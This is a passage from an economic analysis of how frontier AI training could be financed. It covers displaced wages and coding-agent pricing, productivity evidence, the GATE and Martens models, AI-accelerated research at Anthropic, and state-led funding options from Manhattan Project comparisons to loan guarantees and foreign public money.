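Railways and optical fibre stayed useful for decades after their investors lost their money. Buildings and power connections for AI will last too, but most of the money goes to equipment that companies expect to replace within about six years. A company that stopped investing could still train models on its existing chips, but it would have to start buying again within a few years just to keep the same amount of compute.

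## Coding agents: how much of the human wage bill could pay for training

Businesses spend far more on wages than on software or cloud computing, and no other source of private money is as large. If AI can do work that employers now pay people to do, some of those wages could become revenue for AI companies, which could spend part of it on training.

| Pay | Yearly total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World labour income | about $58 trillion | 52.4% of world output in 2024, the International Labour Organization's estimate of labour's share |
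| US white-collar wages | about $4.5 trillion | Management, business, computing, engineering, science, legal and office jobs in May 2024 |
| US software developers' wages | about $240 billion | About 1.65 million people earning $145,000 on average in May 2024 |

The American totals are rough sums from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey. They leave out benefits and payroll taxes, which add about 40% to what an employee costs.

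### The wages behind a $100 billion training budget

AI companies would receive only part of the wages that their products save, and would spend only part of that revenue on training. So:

wages displaced = training budget ÷ (share of revenue spent on training × share of displaced wages that AI companies capture)

If AI companies can devote a quarter of their revenue to training, they need $400 billion of revenue a year to spend $100 billion on it. If they capture a fifth of the wages they displace, AI has to take over work that now earns people $2 trillion a year. That is eight times the combined earnings of all American software developers and more than two-fifths of US white-collar wages, but only 3.4% of world labour income.

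| Share of displaced wages captured | Wages AI must displace | Share of world labour income |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.8 trillion | 1.4% |
| 20% | $2 trillion | 3.4% |
| 10% | $4 trillion | 7% |
| 5% | $8 trillion | 14% |

A quarter of revenue may be too cautious an assumption. Anthropic spent about 37% of its revenue on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, and at that rate $1.35 trillion of displaced wages would be enough.

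Programming alone could not pay for budgets of this size. If AI did all the work of American software developers and AI companies captured a fifth of the developers' pay, they would have $48 billion in revenue and a training budget of $12 billion, about half of what OpenAI will probably spend on R&D compute this year. OpenAI and Anthropic already had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August. Much of that revenue must therefore come from other countries, other kinds of work and consumers, unless the companies capture far more than a fifth of developers' pay.

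Even all the world's wages could not fund the current growth in training costs for long. If a $100 billion budget tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion after three years. On the same assumptions, AI would then have to displace $54 trillion of wages, or 93% of world labour income, to fund it. At the slower growth rate of 2.4 times a year, AI would have to displace nearly half of world labour income.

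These calculations treat the pool as fixed, which is too pessimistic if AI makes the economy grow or does useful work that nobody pays for today. But the economy would have to grow extraordinarily fast to extend the trend by more than a year or two.

### Why AI companies keep only part of the savings

A customer won't pay more for an AI system than it saves them, and a supplier can't keep charging less than the system costs to run. The price can be anywhere in between, and an invented example shows how wide that range is.

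Suppose a coding agent takes on half the work of a programmer who earns $145,000 a year, which saves the employer $72,500. Checking the agent's work costs $12,500, so the agent is worth $60,000 a year to the employer. The compute it uses costs $5,000.

If only one company sold such an agent, it could charge almost $60,000, or 83% of the wages saved. If two companies sold equally good agents, each could win customers by undercutting the other, until the price fell close to $5,000, or 7% of the wages saved.

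Open-weight models limit the price even when one company has the best agent. Suppose a free model provides 80% of the best agent's $60,000 benefit, or $48,000, and also costs $5,000 to run, so an employer who uses it gains $43,000. The better agent must leave the employer at least as well off, so its maker can charge at most $17,000, or 23% of the wages saved. If the free model improves to 95% of the benefit, the maximum price falls to $8,000, or 11%.

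A captured share of a fifth is therefore plausible for a company with a clear lead over free models, but probably too high for one with a small lead. Anthropic's high margin shows that competition had not yet pushed its prices close to the cost of compute in early 2026. Large customers still have some bargaining power, because they can divide their work among several suppliers and ask each for a discount.

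Employers also count costs that don't appear on the AI company's bill. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an employer that assigns each task to whichever person or AI system has the lowest total cost. For an AI system, that total includes running costs, a share of the training cost, and an allowance for errors, legal problems and damage to the employer's reputation. The training cost per task falls as the system is used more. A model that cost $1 billion to train adds $1 to the cost of each task if it does a billion tasks, and $100 if it does ten million.

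In the simplest version of the model, employers move the whole task to an AI system as soon as it becomes cheaper than a human worker. Revenue from a new kind of work could then arrive suddenly, but it could also disappear suddenly if another AI system became cheaper. Contracts, habits and switching costs would usually make the change slower in practice.

### What companies pay per programmer

Coding is the best test of the captured share, because coding agents accounted for much of the surge in AI revenue in 2026 and researchers have measured their effects.

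Early coding tools sold for a tiny fraction of the value they may have added. In the largest experiment, Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave a random group access to GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as people typed. Programmers with access completed about 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide. For someone earning $145,000, 26% more work is worth up to $37,700 a year. GitHub charged businesses $19 a month per programmer, or $228 a year, less than 1% of that amount.

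Coding agents cost more, because they can work for hours and companies often pay by usage. In 2025 Anthropic's documentation put typical spending on its agent, Claude Code, at $100 to $200 per programmer per month, or 1–2% of an average American developer's wages. By September 2026 Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If the entire increase had come from the same programmers using the agent more, customers would now be spending $11,000 to $22,000 a year per programmer, or 7–15% of wages. The true figure is probably lower, since customers also gave more employees access.

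Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hopes for much more. In March 2026 he said he would be alarmed if an engineer who earned $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of AI. Nvidia makes the chips for much of that AI, so his remark is better evidence of what suppliers want than of what customers will accept.

Employers can also cap what they spend on agents. If they all set a limit of $1,000 a month for each programmer, AI companies could earn at most about $20 billion a year from agents for American software developers, however much work the agents did. Usage-based pricing raises revenue when agents do more work, but it also lets finance departments limit spending by capping usage.

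### Whether coding agents save as much as people think

Charging more for coding agents captures more of the savings only if the agents do save money. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of whether AI speeds up programmers in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

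The trial was small and its tools are out of date, so it is poor evidence about the agents of 2026. It is more useful as a warning about self-reports. A company can sell a tool that saves nothing if customers believe it helps, but the company could lose that revenue once they measure the tool's effect.

From August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with more programmers and newer tools. Those who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR distrusted these estimates because many programmers left out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR researcher Thomas Kwa notes that this unwillingness was strong enough to prevent a proper trial, and that people in a METR survey estimated that AI made them about twice as fast (Kwa (2026)).

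Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code is worth. In his simplest model, half of a researcher's time before AI went to coding and AI helps with nothing else. Then:

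researcher's output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work give similar answers. But AI may write longer programs to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for that, and for AI probably helping less with the most important code, lowers the multiple to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

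An employer whose programmers became 2.5 times as productive could do the same work with 40% of them and save 60% of their wages. On a $145,000 salary the saving is $87,000, so a bill of $11,000 to $22,000 per programmer for coding agents would be roughly 13–25% of it. The heaviest users could therefore spend a fifth of their saving on agents, but this calculation uses a generous estimate of spending and a productivity gain at an AI company with unusually good access to its own models. A typical employer probably saves less and spends less.

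Much of the extra code also doesn't replace paid human work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Four years at the average American developer's wage comes to $580,000, but Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have been done, so it freed up no salary to pay for it. Kwa gives smaller examples from METR, where people now generate tools and analyses that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Customers may be willing to pay a few dollars for such work but not anything near the wages it would have cost.

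### What employment figures can show

A job loss is evidence of displaced wages only if AI caused it. Official surveys count jobs by occupation and industry, but they don't record why a job disappeared. The surveys for 2026 can show when hiring slowed and in which occupations, but by themselves they can't show whether the cause was AI, high interest rates or a fall in sales. Banerjee and colleagues point out that several steps lie between a tool that could do part of a job and a lost job. An employer has to adopt the tool, give it the task and then decide to employ fewer people.

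In 2025 economists at Stanford found from payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers kept their jobs. This would fit with AI taking over junior work, but the fall began before coding agents worked well, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic.

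Employers cited AI as the reason for about 55,000 of the job cuts they announced in the United States in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs. Some of them may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Even if all the workers earned a software developer's average wage, the cuts would have saved about $8 billion a year, less than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in 2025. Most AI revenue that year must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as consumers, employers who left vacancies unfilled, or employers who wanted more work from the same staff.

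AI companies have grown without waiting for mass layoffs, which is encouraging for them. But employers that keep their staff must pay for AI from a source other than saved wages, and they may cut AI spending first when profits fall.

### GATE: the investment that automation could justify

Two economic models reach very different conclusions about whether the gains from automation can justify rising AI costs. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy that decides each year how much of its output to invest in AI:

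1. The economy buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms.
2. These raise its effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms.
3. Compute used for training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and compute used for inference determines how much of that work it does.
4. Automated tasks raise output, since a country can add digital workers much faster than human ones.
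5. The economy invests part of the extra output in more AI.

Epoch AI reported that investment in computing might exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level when it released its model. In one set of its simulations, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion. That is about a fifth of world output and more than 30 times the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2026.

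These numbers describe what would be best for society, not what companies would choose. *GATE* has no companies or prices. It assumes a single planner who wants people to consume as much as possible over time and counts every benefit, whoever receives it.

Suppose an AI investment costs $30 and brings society $100 of benefits. The planner makes the investment, but a company that captures a fifth of the benefits receives only $20 and does not invest unless somebody else pays at least $10 of the cost. The model leaves out this captured share, although it can include a general shortfall in AI research spending that arises for this kind of reason. Epoch AI interprets the $25 trillion as a sign that the world may be investing far too little in AI.

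The standard version also assumes that the planner knows how much compute full automation would take. Nobody knows this, and an optional version with uncertainty leads to lower investment. But *GATE* also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which could make its growth estimates too low. Epoch AI admits that the model surely misses important parts of the economy, and worries that adding more and more bottlenecks to bring the numbers down could simply force the model to produce the result people expect.

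### Martens: the productivity needed to break even

In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, Martens (2024), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, asks how AI companies could recover their costs. He calculates that if costs keep growing at the rate Cottier and colleagues found, training a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. If five companies each built their own computing infrastructure, they would invest $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035, which is more than the world's annual output.

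Martens concludes that the trend must break, and the 2035 figure is enough to support that conclusion. The 2030 figure is less alarming than he suggests, because he describes it as 7% of world GDP, but by his own forecasts it is 7% of world investment and less than 2% of GDP.

His break-even calculation is simple. Digital companies make up a tenth of the economy and invest $1 trillion in AI. This makes the other nine-tenths 3% more productive and so raises total GDP by 2.7%. The investment pays for itself if:

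GDP × 2.7% × share of the gain that AI companies capture = $1 trillion

| Share of the gain captured | GDP needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100% | $37 trillion |
| 50% | $74 trillion |
| 20% | $185 trillion |

The first two shares are from Martens, although he gives $72 trillion for the second. He considers half the gain a more realistic share than all of it, and the GDP this requires is close to the $75 trillion he gives for all advanced economies. He therefore thinks AI spending is likely to stall at $1 trillion of investment unless productivity grows faster. If the share is a fifth, as in the wage calculation, even the whole world economy would be too small.

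The calculation counts the gain for only one year, but employers normally still know how to use a technology after that, so the same investment may bring in money for longer. If the gain lasted five years, about as long as the chips do, the GDP needed would fall to $15 trillion at a captured share of half and $37 trillion at a fifth. Either would be well within reach. But an AI company could not count on keeping the same share for five years, since open-weight models match the best closed ones after about four months. The GDP needed is probably between the one-year and five-year figures.

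Martens expects productivity gains to come slowly. He cites research on earlier digital technologies showing that productivity fell before it rose, because companies first had to reorganise their work and train their staff. Forecasts of the gain from AI over a decade ranged from 0.5%, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to nearly 10%, by Goldman Sachs. Even the higher forecast is less than 1% a year, far below the 3% in Martens's example.

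Cheaper AI might not increase total spending on AI either. Martens cites the economist William Nordhaus, who studied computers, phones and telecommunications, whose prices fell rapidly for two decades, and found no clear evidence that their share of the economy rose or fell. If AI follows the same pattern, customers will get far more work for their money without AI companies earning a larger share of GDP.

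### The assumptions that separate the two models

| Assumption | *GATE* | Martens |
|---|---|---|
| Who must benefit | Society as a whole | The companies that pay for AI |
| Size of the gain | Grows as AI automates more tasks, possibly all of them | 3% higher productivity in most of the economy |
| Period that counts | All future years, with later ones counting for less | One year |
| Main sources of delay | The cost of expanding quickly and tasks that AI can't yet do | Slow changes inside the companies that use AI |

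The assumed size of the gain explains much of the difference. If AI could do nearly all work, spending even 10% of world GDP would be reasonable. If it only makes most workers 3% more productive, $1 trillion is hard to justify. Progress since 2024 supports the more optimistic view of what AI can do, but Martens's doubts about how fast it will be adopted are harder to dismiss.

The first row matters just as much for training budgets. Even if *GATE* is entirely right about the benefits of automation, private companies could still be unable to pay for the investment it recommends, because most of the benefits would go to their customers. Large technology companies can capture some of these benefits through their other products, and governments could collect part of the rest through taxes.

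### Whether AI researchers save the laboratories money

Staff were a large part of the cost of earlier AI models, so a company that automated its own research might spend less on salaries and more on chips.

The savings would be small compared with current compute bills. Anthropic's costs other than compute, including staff and sales, ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If AI halved them, Anthropic would have another $8 billion a year for compute. According to You's figures, its annual compute bill now rises by $8 billion in about seven weeks. Part of the saving would be in shares rather than cash.

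AI agents that do research also need compute. Anthropic describes an experiment in which two people spent about a week studying how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. They closed 23% of the gap between the weaker model's results and the best possible result. A group of Claude agents then closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of compute. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for research staff, the two people cost about $13,000. The agents achieved much more for the money, but they did not make the project cheaper. Their result also didn't transfer well to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

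A dispute about METR's recent investigation of Anthropic is partly about whether this happens throughout a laboratory. METR spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

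The twofold estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check how they arrived at 80%.

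Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI helps them produce and program more ideas, a laboratory has good reason to buy more compute for experiments as well. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

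Suppose AI doubles total labour, counting the work of both people and AI. With the same compute, progress becomes about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. Each chip used for experiments is then 1.46 times as productive, so a chip that was barely worth renting is now worth well over its rent. If chips stay the same price and progress stays as valuable, the laboratory should keep adding compute until compute has doubled too, which makes progress twice as fast as it was originally.

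On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that acceleration and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% is really the combined effect of both, AI's own share is 44% and the extra compute's is 36%. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below half.

Part of this disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra compute. If Anthropic bought that compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect, but Anthropic pays for the compute in either case.

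Tadepalli's argument is weaker if compute is scarce. Anthropic was already paying a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, so it may have bought less compute than the model's optimal amount. AI would then deserve more of the credit, and researchers would have more ideas than they could test.

The estimate of how much AI has helped also depends on how much compute has grown. In Greenblatt's model, AI has to make labour about 3.5 times as productive to double progress if R&D compute does not change, but only twice as productive if compute doubles too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much larger gain in labour productivity. She reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for AI to have doubled overall progress. If labour and experiment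 compute matter equally, labour must then be four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as the easiest are made first. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in step with labour, the range of four to nine would fall to two to three.

Some of the people involved had recently expected much less. When Anthropic's employees estimated in March 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, Redwood Research called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

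All these models imply that AI researchers increase a laboratory's demand for compute. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If Cotra is right, AI is mostly adding research that Anthropic could not have obtained by hiring, so there are no equivalent wages to cut.

The opposite could happen if AI researchers became very good at learning from fewer or smaller experiments. A laboratory could then make the same progress with less compute. But its rivals would eventually have the same methods, and a laboratory racing against them would probably use the savings to run more experiments.

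Outsiders may soon be able to check which effect is stronger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute, and it includes a first set of the company's own figures. If AI's share of research keeps rising and R&D compute per researcher rises with it, automation is adding to the training budget that customers and investors have to fund.

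## A state-led project: the Manhattan and Apollo comparison, and public money today

A government can pay for an AI model through taxes and borrowing, without expecting customers to repay the cost. It may decide that falling behind a rival country would be worse than losing the money. Americans who argue for a state-led project usually point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made its top recommendation a similar project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

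### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Total in 2025 dollars | about $33 billion | $309 billion |
| Cost of the peak year at the time | about $0.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Peak share of US GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The same share of US GDP in 2026 | about $128 billion | about $128 billion |

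The Manhattan total and both peak shares come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Apollo totals come from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. They are higher than NASA's own total of $19.4 billion because they include $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and overhead.

The Congressional Research Service dates the peak of Manhattan Project spending to 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944, which is more likely. At its peak, the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, which implies that federal spending was around 40% of GDP. It was in 1944, but by 1946 it had fallen to about 25%. The project's total cost was about 1% of one year's GDP, the share that Carey used as a ceiling in 2018.

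The last row of the table assumes a GDP of about $32 trillion. Apollo's most expensive year cost roughly $42 billion in inflation-adjusted dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, but spending the same share of GDP today would cost three times as much. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, use 0.8% of GDP for Apollo because they count all NASA spending at the time, which would be about $256 billion today.

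Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on industrial construction. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80% paid for the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and only 4% for Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs. Data centre capex is therefore a reasonable comparison.

### How much a state project would add to private spending

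Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend about 2.3% of US GDP on capex this year, nearly six times the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Spending at this level may also last longer. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect the largest data centre companies to spend about 3% of GDP in every year from 2027 to 2029.

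A state project on the Manhattan scale, at $128 billion a year, would add only about 18% to the four companies' capex. But the same money added to OpenAI's 2026 compute bill, roughly $50 billion, would make that bill 3.6 times as large.

Even that would only bring forward spending that OpenAI may reach anyway. If its compute spending kept tripling every year, it would grow 3.6-fold in about 14 months without any public money. At the growth rate in OpenAI's own forecasts, about 1.6-fold a year, this would take less than three years.

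No government could keep multiplying such a budget for long either. If the combined $178 billion tripled every year, it would reach $4.8 trillion after three years, or 15% of today's US GDP. The federal government now spends about $7 trillion a year.

### Epoch AI's study of a national project

Berg and Ho asked in July 2025 what the United States could train if it gathered the country's AI chips into one project and spent as much of its GDP as it had on NASA. They assumed political support and concentrated on physical limits. Their calculation, in steps:

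| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $244 billion a year for three years | $732 billion |
| Money for hardware | 80% of the budget | $586 billion |
| Peak speed of the chips | 22 billion FLOP per second for each dollar at first, improving 1.3 times a year | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
| Training run | 100 days at 40% of peak speed, with 8-bit arithmetic doubling the speed | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

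If the hardware lost its value evenly over four years, it would lose about $40 billion in those 100 days, about 80 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run.

Berg and Ho's second method extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue and assumed that the project would get all the American share of the chips, which gave the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s. They put the resulting run at about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, although their assumptions about speed give just under 2 × 10^29. The lower figure is also their headline estimate for the end of 2027. It is about 500 times the compute of Grok 3, then the largest known run, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4. On the existing trend, developers would have reached it about two years later.

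Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply this from the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to open in 2027. The government could get the equipment first by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones.

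The power estimate is probably too low. It allows 274 watts for each H100-equivalent, but by the study's own figures an H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts. Chips would take more than four years to become that efficient at the assumed improvement of 40% a year. Berg and Ho also assumed 40% utilisation and apparently applied it to power as well as speed, but chips computing at 40% of their peak speed still draw most of their rated power. If power isn't scaled down for utilisation, the project could need up to 18 gigawatts, twice the capacity of the planned gas plants.

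Private spending has since overtaken the study's budget. The four large technology companies' capex for 2026 alone is about equal to the $732 billion that Berg and Ho assumed for three years. Epoch AI counted chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s worldwide already at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of them in the United States. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the country will have the study's 27 million around the end of 2026, a year early.

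But these chips belong to many owners, who use most of them for work other than training frontier models. The government might therefore help most by using its legal power to combine them. Berg and Ho estimated that combining the chips would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which would save about a year.

Consolidation would have a large cost that doesn't appear in the budget. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same chips to serve customers, and their combined revenue run rate was $105 billion in August 2026. If the government took all their machines for 100 days, the two companies would lose about $29 billion of revenue.

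Berg and Ho list other reasons for doubt. Developers need time for trial runs before such a large jump in scale, and a sudden surge in demand would raise chip prices. The US government might start the project in response to a war over Taiwan, but the same war might cut off most of the project's chips.

The closest the United States has come to a state-led AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. It provided no new money, which only Congress can appropriate, and did not take over private chips.

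### A partnership of allied governments and companies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes sharing the cost among the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. The allies would include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. His case rests on how quickly he expects costs to rise with each generation of models:

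| Generation | Final training run | Cluster that trains it | Size of the cluster in H100s | Date of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion | 10,000 | 2022 |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion | 100,000 | 2025 |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | 1 million | 2028 |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | 10–30 million | 2030 |
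| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion | 100 million | after 2030 |

The names stand for steps in scale and don't necessarily describe the models that OpenAI released. All the rows after GPT-4 are predictions. The prediction for 2025 was fairly accurate, since GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 cost $400 million to $500 million and the hardware in the leading supercomputer cost $7 billion.

Belfield compares the project to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin built for the United States and several allies. Partners that paid more got more technology, more of the subcontracts and earlier deliveries. He puts the initial development cost at $400 billion and admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

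His AI partnership would grow in stages:

1. Governments and companies agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of chips in advance, since other buyers will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a cluster in the United States, trains a frontier model and gives its members access.
3. If this succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster and repeat the process every one to two years.
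4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it, so private developers join or work with smaller models.
5. The partnership negotiates inspections and other agreements with rival countries.

Governments would probably borrow their share. Spreading the debt over several countries might make it cheaper, because no single government would bear all the risk. The allies' combined GDP is about the same as that of the United States, so if they also contributed 0.4% of GDP, the budget would roughly double to $250 billion a year.

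Belfield also argues that full nationalisation is unlikely, partly because buying the companies at market price would cost a government trillions of dollars. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion now equals almost ten years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share. A partnership would keep private investors' money in the project, and companies would cooperate because they could still make a profit.

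The same point weakens Belfield's financial case. He thought a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be a "betting the company" investment even for the largest firms. Private developers are now planning one, the 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI has leased. If investors and suppliers will pay for it, governments have less financial reason to do so. His other arguments, about safety, legitimacy and peace, do not depend on companies running out of money. But he ranks an allied partnership as less feasible than a private project or one run by a single country.

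### Routes for public money

A government can support training without running a project of its own. The five main routes help different companies:

- **Direct funding.** The government pays for a computer or a model and may own the result. A public grant paid for BLOOM's training, for example. This is the only route that ensures the money goes to training.
- **Purchases.** The government becomes a customer. In June and July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each, first to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Even the full $800 million would be less than a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026.
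- **Equity stakes.** The government buys part of a company and shares any profits. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that it had already awarded but not yet paid.
- **Loan guarantees.** The government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so the borrower pays less interest.
- **Tax relief.** The government collects less tax from companies that invest. A US law of July 2025 lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

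Tax relief may already be worth more to AI companies than the other routes, though it is hard to measure. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and deducts the cost at once reduces its tax by $21 billion in the first year, at the US corporate rate of 21%. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $4.2 billion each year. The total is the same, but the immediate deduction gives the company the money sooner, which at 6% interest is worth about $2.3 billion, or just over 2% of the price of the chips.

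The same rule could leave the four technology companies with up to $118 billion of extra cash in the first year if applied to the roughly $700 billion of equipment they will buy in 2026. As a share of GDP, that is close to the Manhattan Project's peak. The true amount is certainly lower, because buildings and foreign data centres do not qualify, earlier tax rules already allowed fast deductions, and the companies may not have enough taxable profit. A loss-making laboratory gets no immediate benefit, but its landlords and the companies that lease it chips may.

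A loan guarantee can support a large amount of borrowing at a small cost to the budget. Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of loans and this cuts the interest rate from 8.5% to 5%. The borrower saves $3.5 billion a year. If the borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting and half the money would then be lost, the expected cost to the government is $5 billion. American budget rules generally count that expected cost instead of the full $100 billion, so Congress has to approve only $5 billion. But if the borrower defaults, taxpayers lose $50 billion.

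Lenders can rely more on a public guarantee than on one from a supplier such as Broadcom or Nvidia, because a government could still pay in an AI slump. The guarantee also encourages them to lend to projects they would otherwise refuse.

### The dispute over a federal guarantee for OpenAI

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal guarantee at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025. She said a guarantee could lower the cost of financing chips and let OpenAI borrow more against them. Critics asked why taxpayers should insure a company with about $1.4 trillion in commitments. Within hours, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that she had chosen the wrong word.

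David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI the next day. He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a strong argument against rescuing a single developer, but it is weaker if the developers all depend on the same lenders and chip suppliers, because the same slump could hurt them all.

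Altman wrote that day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed guarantees only for chip factories in the United States, and suggested that governments could build and own computing infrastructure for themselves. OpenAI had, however, requested other public support in a letter to the White House in October. It asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and the makers of servers and grid equipment, and proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers.

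A guarantee for a chip factory increases the supply of chips for every buyer, while one for OpenAI's data centres mostly helps OpenAI outbid other buyers. But the letter asked for a lot even without a guarantee, because a 35% tax credit on a $100 billion data centre would be worth $35 billion, far more than the interest saved in the loan example.

Private companies have since taken on the role Friar described. Broadcom and Google are supporting Anthropic's lenders, and Nvidia is negotiating a guarantee for OpenAI.

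Some foreign public money may also reach OpenAI's suppliers. In February 2026 the American and Japanese governments chose a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, as one of the first projects under Japan's pledge to invest $550 billion in the United States. SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, would operate the plant. Japanese state institutions provide much of the finance under that pledge as loans and guarantees, so they could support OpenAI's electricity supply without lending to OpenAI.

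### Public money in China, the Gulf and Europe

Announcements of public money for AI often combine cash, loans and private investment that the government hopes to attract. Only some of the money is for computing, and even less is for training frontier models.

| Announcement | Amount | Kind of commitment | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Capital that state shareholders pay in over several years | Chip factories and equipment |
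| China's national AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Capital for investment | Stakes in AI companies |
| Bank of China's AI plan, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | Target for loans and other finance | The whole AI industry |
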